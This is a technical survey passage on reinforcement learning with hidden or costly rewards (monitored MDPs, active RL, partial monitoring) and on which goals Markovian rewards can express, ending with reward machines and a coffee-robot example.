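Parisi and colleagues compared five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the simplest task, it can give up 0.2 on any step to see its reward. A second task adds cells with a penalty of −10. In the third, the agent turns monitoring on or off by pressing a button in the grid, and loses 0.2 for every step while it is on. In each task, the best policy reaches the goal safely while losing as little reward as possible to monitoring.

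| What the agent does about a missing reward | Simple grid | With penalties | With penalties and a button | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | fails | fails | fails | crosses penalty cells while unmonitored |
| Skips the update | fails | fails | fails | always seeks monitoring |
| Keeps separate value tables for the two rewards and adds them | optimal | optimal | fails | walks into a wall |
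| Keeps separate tables and puts the environment reward first | optimal | optimal | fails | leaves the monitor on |
| Fills it in from a reward model | optimal | optimal | optimal | none |

All 100 runs of each method reached the same policy within 10,000 steps, so the failures were not due to luck. An agent that treats $\bot$ as 0 uses monitoring when it reaches the goal, because it then sees a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while an unmonitored arrival appears to earn nothing.

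When the monitor is on in the starting corner, the environment table gives the highest value to going down, along the safe route. The monitor table gives the highest value to going right, across the penalty cells, because that ends the episode sooner and with it the negative rewards for monitoring. The sum of the two tables is highest for moves into the wall, which leave the agent where it is.

Even with the reward model, learning was slower than with Q-learning that saw every reward. Q-learning was up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy, and the gap grew with more complicated monitors.

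### Exploring without optimism

A reward model is useful only if the agent gathers data for it. Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning the agent overestimates the value of anything it hasn't tried enough. When it then receives a low reward, it lowers its estimate and tries something else.

In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor where this fails. A small coin lies at the near end and a large coin at the far end, but the agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. If it collects a coin without pressing the button, it sees $\bot$ and its estimate of the coin's value stays high. Both coins therefore still look equally valuable, so the agent keeps collecting the nearer one. Pressing the button seems to bring only a penalty, although the agent can't discover the difference between the coins without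 it. A reward model doesn't help, because it has no observations to learn from.

Their alternative chooses where to explore without using rewards at all. At every step $t$, the agent finds the state and action it has tried least often, $(s^G, a^G)$, and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t(s^G, a^G)}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of times it has tried that pair. If $\beta_t$ exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, for example, the agent keeps exploring during the first million steps until it has tried every pair about 14 times. Since $\log t$ grows slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time but never stops for good, and the authors prove that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy under the three conditions above.

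To reach its targets quickly, the agent learns a separate set of values for each state-action pair, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that pair and 0 for everything else. It can always observe this reward, whatever the monitor does. The drawback is that an environment with 100 pairs needs 100 tables of 100 entries.

The experiments covered several small environments and five monitors. One monitor hid non-zero rewards at random half the time, and the others made the agent ask for the reward, press a button, find which of several experts was available, or carry out a sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs of each, directed exploration was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism remained the best choice when the environment was deterministic and the agent saw every reward, but it failed even when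 rewards were only hidden at random.

### Giving up on rewards that never appear

Directed exploration still assumes that every reward can be seen eventually. Kazemipour and colleagues removed this assumption with an algorithm that estimates the rewards and the transitions of both processes and plans with those estimates. Leaving out its similar treatment of monitor rewards and transitions, it plans as if the environment reward were

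$$\tilde r^e = \begin{cases} \bar r^e + \dfrac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}} & \text{if the agent has seen this reward } N > 0 \text{ times} \\[2mm] r^e_{\min} & \text{if it has never seen it} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r^e$ is the average of the rewards seen so far, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the size of the optimistic bonus. The agent is therefore optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times and assumes the worst about those it has never seen.

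By itself, this pessimism would keep the agent away from rewards that are merely hard to observe. The agent therefore spends some episodes trying to see new rewards. In these episodes, it uses an optimistic estimate of its chance of seeing a reward after $n$ failed attempts, $1 - e^{-\beta'/n}$, where $\beta'$ is a constant. If $\beta' = 5$, the estimate is 63% after 5 failures and about 5% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying. In practice, the number of these episodes grew only as the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

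The paper also gives the first limit on how long learning in a Mon-MDP can take. With high probability, the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the minimax policy on at most about

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. Reducing $\rho$ from 100% to 5% makes the bound 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

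They tested the algorithm in a grid that contained a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells whose reward of −10 was never shown. Even when a working monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure. Directed exploration kept returning to those cells because nothing corrected its random initial estimates of them, though starting with pessimistic estimates would fix this in the long run. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5. Giving it a correct model of the 5% monitor in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30% on average. The researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment, so it might learn more slowly on a new problem.

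### Guessing rewards that nobody has shown

People usually use what they know about familiar situations to make guesses about new ones. Someone who has learned to water plants in the kitchen will assume that similar plants in the bedroom also need water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the reward table with a neural network that could generalize in this way. A simulated robot tended eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It received +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The task had more than $10^{18}$ possible states, far too many for a table.

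In the first experiment, the robot could see its reward by taking a penalty of 0.2. It soon stopped doing this and watered the plants correctly. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero took the penalty at every step, and one that skipped missing rewards took it whenever it watered a plant.

Next, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot can never observe whether watering on the right is harmful. The network predicted that it wasn't, and the robot earned almost as much on the right as on the left. A minimax agent would assign the lowest possible reward, −1, to every action on the right, including standing still, so it would stay on the left and leave half the plants dry.

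The same guesses were wrong when the researchers put four cacti on the right and set a penalty of −1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the cacti looked different. Nothing the robot could observe distinguished this room from one where cacti need water, so more training would not have helped.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Their predictions were similar for familiar plants but could differ for new ones. At each update, the algorithm drew 10 networks at random and improved the policy using either the 5 most pessimistic or only the most pessimistic. In a room with ordinary plants, cacti and several unfamiliar kinds of plant, the original robot watered one unfamiliar kind about 4 times per episode, though this estimate is uncertain (95%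 confidence interval 0.8 to 8). Both cautious versions watered that kind about 0.8 times per episode, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the original did.

This kind of caution is less drastic than the minimax rule because it depends on how much the networks disagree. However, it may lead the agent not to water an unfamiliar plant that needs it. It also gives no protection when all the networks make the same mistake.

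### Paying to see a reward

The simplest monitor shows the agent any reward in exchange for a fixed penalty. Researchers studied this case, called active reinforcement learning, before anyone had defined Mon-MDPs. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate a patient costs £5,000. If the better treatment is worth £2 more per patient and 1,000 patients remain, identifying it can gain at most £2,000, so another evaluation isn't worthwhile.

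At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to ask ($i_t = 1$) or not ($i_t = 0$), and the query cost $c$ comes off its total:

$$\text{Return} = \sum_{t} \left(r_t - i_t c\right)$$

Standard exploration methods fail here because asking to see the reward never changes what the agent earns from the current action, so asking always looks worse than not asking by exactly $c$. Optimistic agents plan as if their optimistic guesses about the rewards were known facts, so they have no reason to ask.

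In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied when seeing a reward is worth the penalty for asking to see it. In a multi-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and there is no changing state, the agent should ask for a while and then stop for good. This is because an agent that declines to ask once has the same information at the next step, and less time to use anything it would learn by asking. With several states, the agent also has to decide in which states to ask. For example, every chess game starts from the same position, so a reward attached to that position can't affect which policy is best, and the agent would gain nothing by asking to see it.

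Schulze and Evans built an agent that plans by simulating possible futures, including what it might learn from asking about the reward. A question helps only if the agent then uses the answer well over many steps, so most simulated questions look like mistakes. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, their agent averaged a total of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that asked about each state and action a fixed number of times. On a longer task with ten states and 50 episodes, the simple rule did better, 42.9 to 32.9, because 200,000 simulations per decision no longer covered enough of the possible futures.

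Active learning can also start from existing data. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), the agent has a fixed dataset with no rewards and can get reward labels for only a limited number of states. It then learns a reward model and a policy from those labels.

### Partial monitoring in bandits

Bandit researchers have a more complete theory of hidden rewards, called partial monitoring, for problems in which actions have no effect on future states. Two tables define such a problem. One gives the loss for each action and outcome, and the other gives the signal that the agent sees instead of the loss. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, use the example of a spam filter that can ask the recipient about a message at a cost $c$:

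| Action | Loss if the message is spam | Loss if it is not | What the filter observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the recipient | $c$ | $c$ | the correct label |
| Send it to the inbox | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| Send it to the spam folder | 0 | 1 | nothing |

The theory measures regret, the extra loss compared with always making the best choice. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, problems with two outcomes fall into four classes according to how the worst-case regret grows over $T$ rounds. It is zero in trivial problems, and grows as $\sqrt{T}$ in easy ones, $T^{2/3}$ in hard ones and $T$ in hopeless ones. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds would be 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000, respectively. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for any finite number of outcomes.

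A problem is easy if the learner can get useful information from actions that are sometimes worth taking anyway. If asking carries a loss of 0.3, asking is the spam filter's best choice whenever the chance of spam is between 30% and 70%, so the problem is easy. If the loss is 0.6, guessing is always better than asking. The problem is then hard, because the filter can learn only by taking an action that is never the best one.

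Krueger and colleagues point out that active bandits are hard for the same reason. In an ordinary bandit, an agent loses little by comparing two nearly equal options, because the worse one is almost as good. In an active bandit, each observation of a reward deducts a fixed amount from the agent's total, so the agent loses just as much by comparing two options however small the difference between them.

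Mon-MDPs extend this problem to agents whose actions change their future states, but they don't yet have a comparable classification. The division into solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems is based on what an agent can learn in principle and doesn't cover how fast it can learn.

### Small grids and simple monitors

The Mon-MDP experiments all took place in simulated grids or similarly small environments. The methods with guarantees rely on tables or on counting visits, so they don't suit a robot with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Neural networks can be used instead of tables, but then the guarantees no longer hold.

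The monitor is also simpler than a real owner. Its behaviour depends only on the current states and actions, so an owner who checks less often after a month of good work fits the model only if the monitor state includes the robot's record. Feedback concerns the current step, so the model leaves out an owner who complains in the evening about something the robot did that morning. In the published version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) still assume that every reward the robot sees is correct.

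Some agents need to see rewards even after they have finished learning. An agent with several goals may include the rewards it has collected so far as part of its state, so that it can balance those goals. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy changes if such an agent has to use a model's estimates instead of the actual rewards.

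Finally, a Mon-MDP assumes that the hidden reward is Markovian. If the coffee robot's state records only the room, a reward model has the same problem as the room-only learner. It would fill in the same average reward for every unobserved visit to a given room, whether or not anyone had ordered coffee.

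## Which goals need a reward that depends on history

A reward based only on the current room cannot capture what the coffee robot's owner wants, because she cares whether anyone ordered the cup. For many other goals, such as reaching a charger quickly, a Markovian reward is enough. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out exactly which goals such rewards can express.

Bowling and colleagues start from Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004, that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. They argue that if this is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy argued, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms require the reward to be Markovian, although the hypothesis does not.

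### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. They take the environment and its states as given, and consider three ways to state a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies, which might rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked
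- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which might put reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above reaching only a halfway point within twenty

The policies are deterministic and choose each action from the current state alone. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest possible value from the starting state. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

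Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three ways of defining a task includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid. The acceptable policies are to go north, south, east or west everywhere, but any reward that makes all four optimal also makes policies that mix directions optimal.

The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to act differently in the two states. For example, a robot might alternate between meeting rooms A and B, serving coffee or tea on each visit. Its owner wants the rooms to get different drinks but doesn't mind which room gets which. Suppose some Markovian reward makes both acceptable policies optimal.

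1. In an MDP, each state has a fixed set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it picks one of them in every state it visits.
2. Coffee in A and tea in B is optimal, so coffee is a best action in A and tea is a best action in B.
3. Tea in A and coffee in B is also optimal, so tea is a best action in A and coffee is a best action in B.
4. Both drinks are therefore best actions in both rooms. It follows that serving coffee everywhere and serving tea everywhere are optimal too, although the owner wants neither.

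One could relax the requirement and let the acceptable policies have different values, as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. This helps with some tasks. If the owner objects only to tea in both rooms, a reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea is enough, because only the unacceptable policy then earns nothing. It doesn't help with the original task. Let $V_{ct}$ be the value of serving coffee in A and tea in B, and so on. Each value is the sum of a part earned in A and a part earned in B, so

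$$V_{ct} + V_{tc} = V_{cc} + V_{tt}$$

The two policies on the left therefore can't both beat the two on the right.

### Deciding whether a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that there isn't one. These rely on the fact that the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The weight $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The environment determines these weights, so only the rewards are unknown, and requiring one policy to earn at least $\varepsilon$ more than another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming can then find the rewards within some fixed range that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. Those rewards express the task if the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, and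 no rewards express it if the largest $\varepsilon$ is zero. In the meeting rooms example, the equation above makes the largest $\varepsilon$ zero.

The algorithm compares acceptable policies only with their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. This is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving one state at a time. An agent that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through one of these neighbours on the way, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour.

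The algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the task description, but that description can be enormous. With three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies for 4 states and about 3.5 billion for 20 states, and an ordering may include all of them. If the rewards must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, the problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

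To see how often Markovian rewards fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, but the result shows that the failures also occur outside specially constructed examples.

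Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward.

Another of their counterexamples is open to an objection, because the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but neither could anyone watching the agent. Bowling and colleagues argue that defining a goal by the behaviour it calls for leaves too little need for intelligence, since the agent would only have to carry out the policy that defines the goal. They define goals by outcomes instead.

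### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, or between lotteries over histories when chance is involved. The goal does not mention the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this comparison a natural way to connect policies with outcomes, but not the only one.

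Bowling and colleagues begin with four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. For any lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

- Completeness: either $A$ is at least as good as $B$, or $B$ is at least as good as $A$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same chance of $C$ does not change which is better. Someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to one between tea and water.
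- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ that assigns each history a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of $u$ are arbitrary. Abel and Ho conclude that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and gets its meaning from the preferences that the rewards jointly express.

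If the reward may depend on history, these four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ can be the increase in utility described earlier, $r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. Because this reward can require a complete memory of the past, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to identify the goals that need only a Markovian reward.

### The condition for a Markovian reward

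The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different futures, $A$ and $B$. It requires every step to have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for which the following two lotteries are equally good:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

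The axiom is easier to read in terms of utilities. Replacing each lottery by its expected utility, multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearranging gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\left[u(A) - u(B)\right]$$

Putting the same step in front of two futures therefore multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step. A factor of 0.9 shrinks the difference by a tenth, and a factor of 0, as at the end of an episode, removes it. Since the factor can't be negative, adding the same first step to both futures never reverses the preference between them.

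Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markovian reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This has the same form as the return in an MDP, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The main part of the proof starts by setting the utility of the empty history to 0 and letting $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Substituting $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$ in the previous equation then gives the result. Conversely, if the utilities have this form, $r(t)$ cancels when the utility of one future is subtracted from that of the other, and the axiom follows. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean 4.

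The goal "exactly one coffee delivered" fails the condition. Let $u$ be 1 for a history with exactly one delivery and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be a delivery.

- One delivery has utility 1, so $r(d) = 1$.
- Two deliveries have utility 0, so $0 = 1 + \gamma(d) \times 1$, which gives $\gamma(d) = -1$.

A delivery that would add 1 to the utility on its own subtracts 1 when another came before it. The theorem doesn't allow a negative discount, and allowing one wouldn't help, because three deliveries also have utility 0, but with a discount of $-1$ the formula would give $1 + (-1) \times 0 = 1$.

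The original coffee robot fails in the same way. A delivery is worth −4 relative to skipping if no one has ordered and 6 if someone has, so the step in which someone orders would need a factor of 6/(−4), or −1.5. In the meeting rooms, tea is the better drink for B after coffee in A, and coffee is better after tea, so at least one of these first steps has to reverse the preference between the two drinks.

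A designer can therefore check whether anything the agent has already done or seen could reverse which of two futures she wants. If something could, and the state doesn't record it, no Markovian reward will express her goal.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply the question to classes of task that come up in practice. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, not just a choice of the best one. If the designer wants one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markovian reward always exists, giving 0 for the action that the policy takes and −1 for any other. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate add that agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

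Some tasks come with several reward functions and a rule for trading them off. For example, a robot may have four cups a day to share between Alice and Bob, and its owner may want the worse-served person to get as many as possible on average. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

| Policy | Alice's average | Bob's average | Smaller average | Weighted sum |
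|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only Alice | 4 | 0 | 0 | $4w_A$ |
| Serve only Bob | 0 | 4 | 0 | $4w_B$ |
| Toss a coin for each cup | 2 | 2 | 2 | $2w_A + 2w_B$ |

The owner prefers the coin toss to both other policies, but its weighted sum is the average of theirs, so no choice of weights can make it higher than both. The theorem also rules out strict priorities among objectives, counting how many objectives reach their targets, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when the threshold makes no difference.

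A weighted sum works only if the objectives discount the future at the same rate, according to Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. His example is a person who chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

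| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the next day the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again and put off work. By repeating this, they end up with the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, they have to remember that they have already played.

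Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that both the individual and the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that tomorrow's plans are ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. He also assumes that the combined preferences are indifferent between two plans whenever all the individual ones are. Together with two technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the combined discount factor equals every objective's discount factor, which is impossible if the objectives' factors differ. A household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one would face this problem even if each person's reward were Markovian.

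The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the robot or person multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. On the second day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned.

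This makes the plan consistent, but it also means that the first day's preferences determine what happens on every later day, even if the person's tastes change. Pitis suggests a compromise in which old preferences gradually lose their influence. In a version of the example where the person comes to value occasional play, one setting of this rule scored 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 under the first day's preferences and still adapted to the new tastes later.

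### Caution and possibility

Skalse and Abate's next class of tasks involves risk. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often describe more cautious preferences with a utility function that flattens as its input grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of only about 1.66.

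But the choice depends on what the agent has already earned. If it has earned 100, the certain option has a utility of $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ and the gamble has an expected utility of $(\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{111})/2 \approx 10.27$, so the agent should now gamble instead.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward can't capture risk aversion in general. If two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a change of scale and a constant. No Markovian reward therefore has a return equal to the square root of another's, or to any other standard risk-averse function of it. This result covers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. A suitable reward can exist in an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state,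 because the state then reveals the whole history.

The last class of tasks concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal, and one of their examples is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can obey this instruction without ever going back. Whether it has obeyed depends on which routes exist, so the reward has to depend on the environment's transition rules. If the designer knows these rules, they can list the states with no way back and penalise them with an ordinary Markovian reward. But no single reward does this correctly in every environment, and making the list by hand defeats much of the purpose of learning.

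### What a richer state can fix

The usual reply to these results is that the designer chose too poor a state. If the meeting-room robot's state includes the last drink it served, a reward of 1 for serving a different one is Markovian and leads to the behaviour its owner wants. For "exactly one coffee", the reward can be +1 for the first delivery, −1 for the second and 0 for any others, provided that the state keeps count. Several of the goals above need only a little extra memory:

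| Goal | What the state must also record |
|---|---|
| Deliver exactly one coffee | Whether the robot has made no deliveries, one, or more |
| Serve different drinks in the two rooms | The last drink served |
| Maximise the expected square root of the return | The return so far and the current discount |
| Combine work and play | One weight for each objective |

Without a compact summary like these, the state has to hold the entire history, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with their length.

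Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the smallest sufficient memory for a broad class of preferences over a fixed number of periods. His method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for the future, and remain so after any further step they share. For "exactly one coffee", ten opportunities to deliver or skip give 1,024 histories, which merge into three groups: no deliveries, one, and more than one. Some goals need more memory. If the owner wants equal numbers of coffees and teas by the end of the day, the robot has to track the difference between them, which can grow with every cup.

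Even a small memory makes learning harder, because the robot needs separate estimates for being in the kitchen after no deliveries and after one, and someone has to know what to record. Allowing memory in the state also weakens the reward hypothesis. If the state can contain the whole history, every history-dependent reward counts as Markovian, so the claim that Markovian rewards are sufficient adds nothing to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

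More memory doesn't help when a goal violates those axioms, because then no utility function over complete histories represents it. Limits on averages are one example. Suppose the owner wants as many cups as possible, with an average of at most one spill a day. A careful plan that averages 5 cups and 1 spill is better than a hasty one that averages 8 cups and 2 spills, because the hasty plan breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the robot works. The careful plan then averages 2.5 cups and 0.5 spills, and the hasty one averages 4 cups and 1 spill. Both are within the limit, so the hasty plan is better. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside their theory. The owner who cares about the smaller of two averages has the same problem. If she cared instead about the smaller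 of the two totals on each day, a state that counted both people's cups would be enough.

Absolute priorities violate continuity. If no number of cups of coffee could justify even a tiny increase in the chance of injuring someone, then no mixture of "coffee and no injury" with "injury" is exactly as good as "no coffee and no injury". Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which such preferences need a reward with at least two components, which the agent compares in order of priority. They show that the best policies under these rewards, unlike the best policies under constraints, keep many of the convenient properties that the best policies have under ordinary rewards.

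A longer memory also doesn't help when the goal depends on something the history doesn't record. For example, a complete record of where a robot went doesn't show whether it could have returned from each place. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns, alongside its main task, how well it could get back to the start from any state, and uses this estimate to compute its reward. They expect the method to find an optimal policy in small environments, but they have not implemented it.

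## Adding memory so that the reward becomes Markovian

One extra bit of state makes the coffee robot's reward Markovian, but someone has to identify that bit, keep it up to date and give it to the learning algorithm. Researchers have automated much of this work, first for planning programs that already know how their environment behaves, and later for agents that learn by trial and error.

### From a reward formula to extra state

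Researchers call an MDP with a history-dependent reward $R(s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$ a decision process with non-Markovian rewards (NMRDP). Its policies may also depend on the history. Bacchus and colleagues solve such a problem by building an equivalent MDP, in which each state is an original state plus a label that records part of the past. The labels don't change the available actions or the transition probabilities, and each labelled state has the same reward as every history that leads to it. The best policy for the new MDP is therefore also the best for the original problem. For example, if the agent gets a reward only for its first arrival in $s_1$, the new MDP has four labelled states, and only the one for a first arrival has a reward.

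Finding good labels by hand can take a lot of ingenuity. Bacchus and colleagues have the designer describe the reward in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and a program then works out the labels. Their logic looks only backwards, since a reward should depend on what has already happened. It adds several operators to "and", "or" and "not", including these two:

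- $\ominus f$ means that $f$ was true one step ago.
- $f \,\mathsf{S}\, g$ means that $g$ was true at some point and $f$ has been true ever since.

A reward function is a list of formulas with a number attached to each. The reward at any step is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. Let $C$ mean that someone orders coffee and $G$ that the robot delivers a cup. Two formulas then describe the coffee robot's reward:

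$$G \wedge \ominus(\neg G \,\mathsf{S}\, C) : 10, \qquad\qquad G : -4$$

The first formula adds 10 for a delivery if someone ordered earlier and the robot has delivered nothing since. The second deducts 4 for every cup. Other formulas can set deadlines. For example, if three formulas each add 1, for delivery within one, two and three steps of the order, the robot earns 3 for delivering in one step, 2 for delivering in two and 1 for delivering in three.

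To turn a formula into memory, the program uses the fact that "since" can be updated one step at a time. Let $m_t$ be the truth value of $\neg G \,\mathsf{S}\, C$ at step $t$. Then

$$m_t = C_t \vee (\neg G_t \wedge m_{t-1})$$

An order makes $m$ true, a delivery without a new order makes it false, and otherwise $m$ keeps its value. This is the "open order" bit, which the program has derived from the formula alone. The two values of $m$ are the states of an automaton, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur.

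Some short formulas need a lot of memory. If the reward depends on whether someone ordered exactly 20 steps ago, the agent has to remember whether someone ordered at each of the last 20 steps, which gives $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Thiébaux and colleagues compared several ways of translating formulas. A quick translation tracks every part of every formula, while a slower one drops distinctions that can no longer affect a reward, such as whether an order is open after the only coffee machine has broken for good. The logic cannot describe a reward for a property holding for an even number of steps in a row, although a two-state automaton can keep track of that.

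### Reward machines

These translations were designed for planners that know the environment's transition probabilities. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in *Reward Machines*. They point out that artificial agents don't perceive rewards naturally and that "someone must program those reward functions". Since the program already exists, they see little reason to hide it from the agent.

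A reward machine is a reward program written as an automaton. It consists of:

- a finite set of states $U$, including a starting state and possibly final states that end the task
- a set of named events, such as "order" and "delivery"
- a transition function $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$, which gives the next machine state when the events $\sigma$ occur in state $u$
- an output function $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$, which gives the reward

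In a more general version, the output can also depend on details of the step, such as how much force a robot used.

A separate labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ turns each step in the environment into a set of events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The robot moves left onto the coffee machine's square, then right once and down twice to the office. The labelling function reduces these four moves to "coffee", nothing, nothing and "office". It omits the coordinates because the reward doesn't depend on them.

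The running example needs a machine with two states:

| Machine state | Events in this step | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open order | none | 0 | no open order |
| No open order | order | 0 | open order |
| No open order | delivery | −4 | no open order |
| Open order | none, or another order | 0 | open order |
| Open order | delivery | +6 | no open order |

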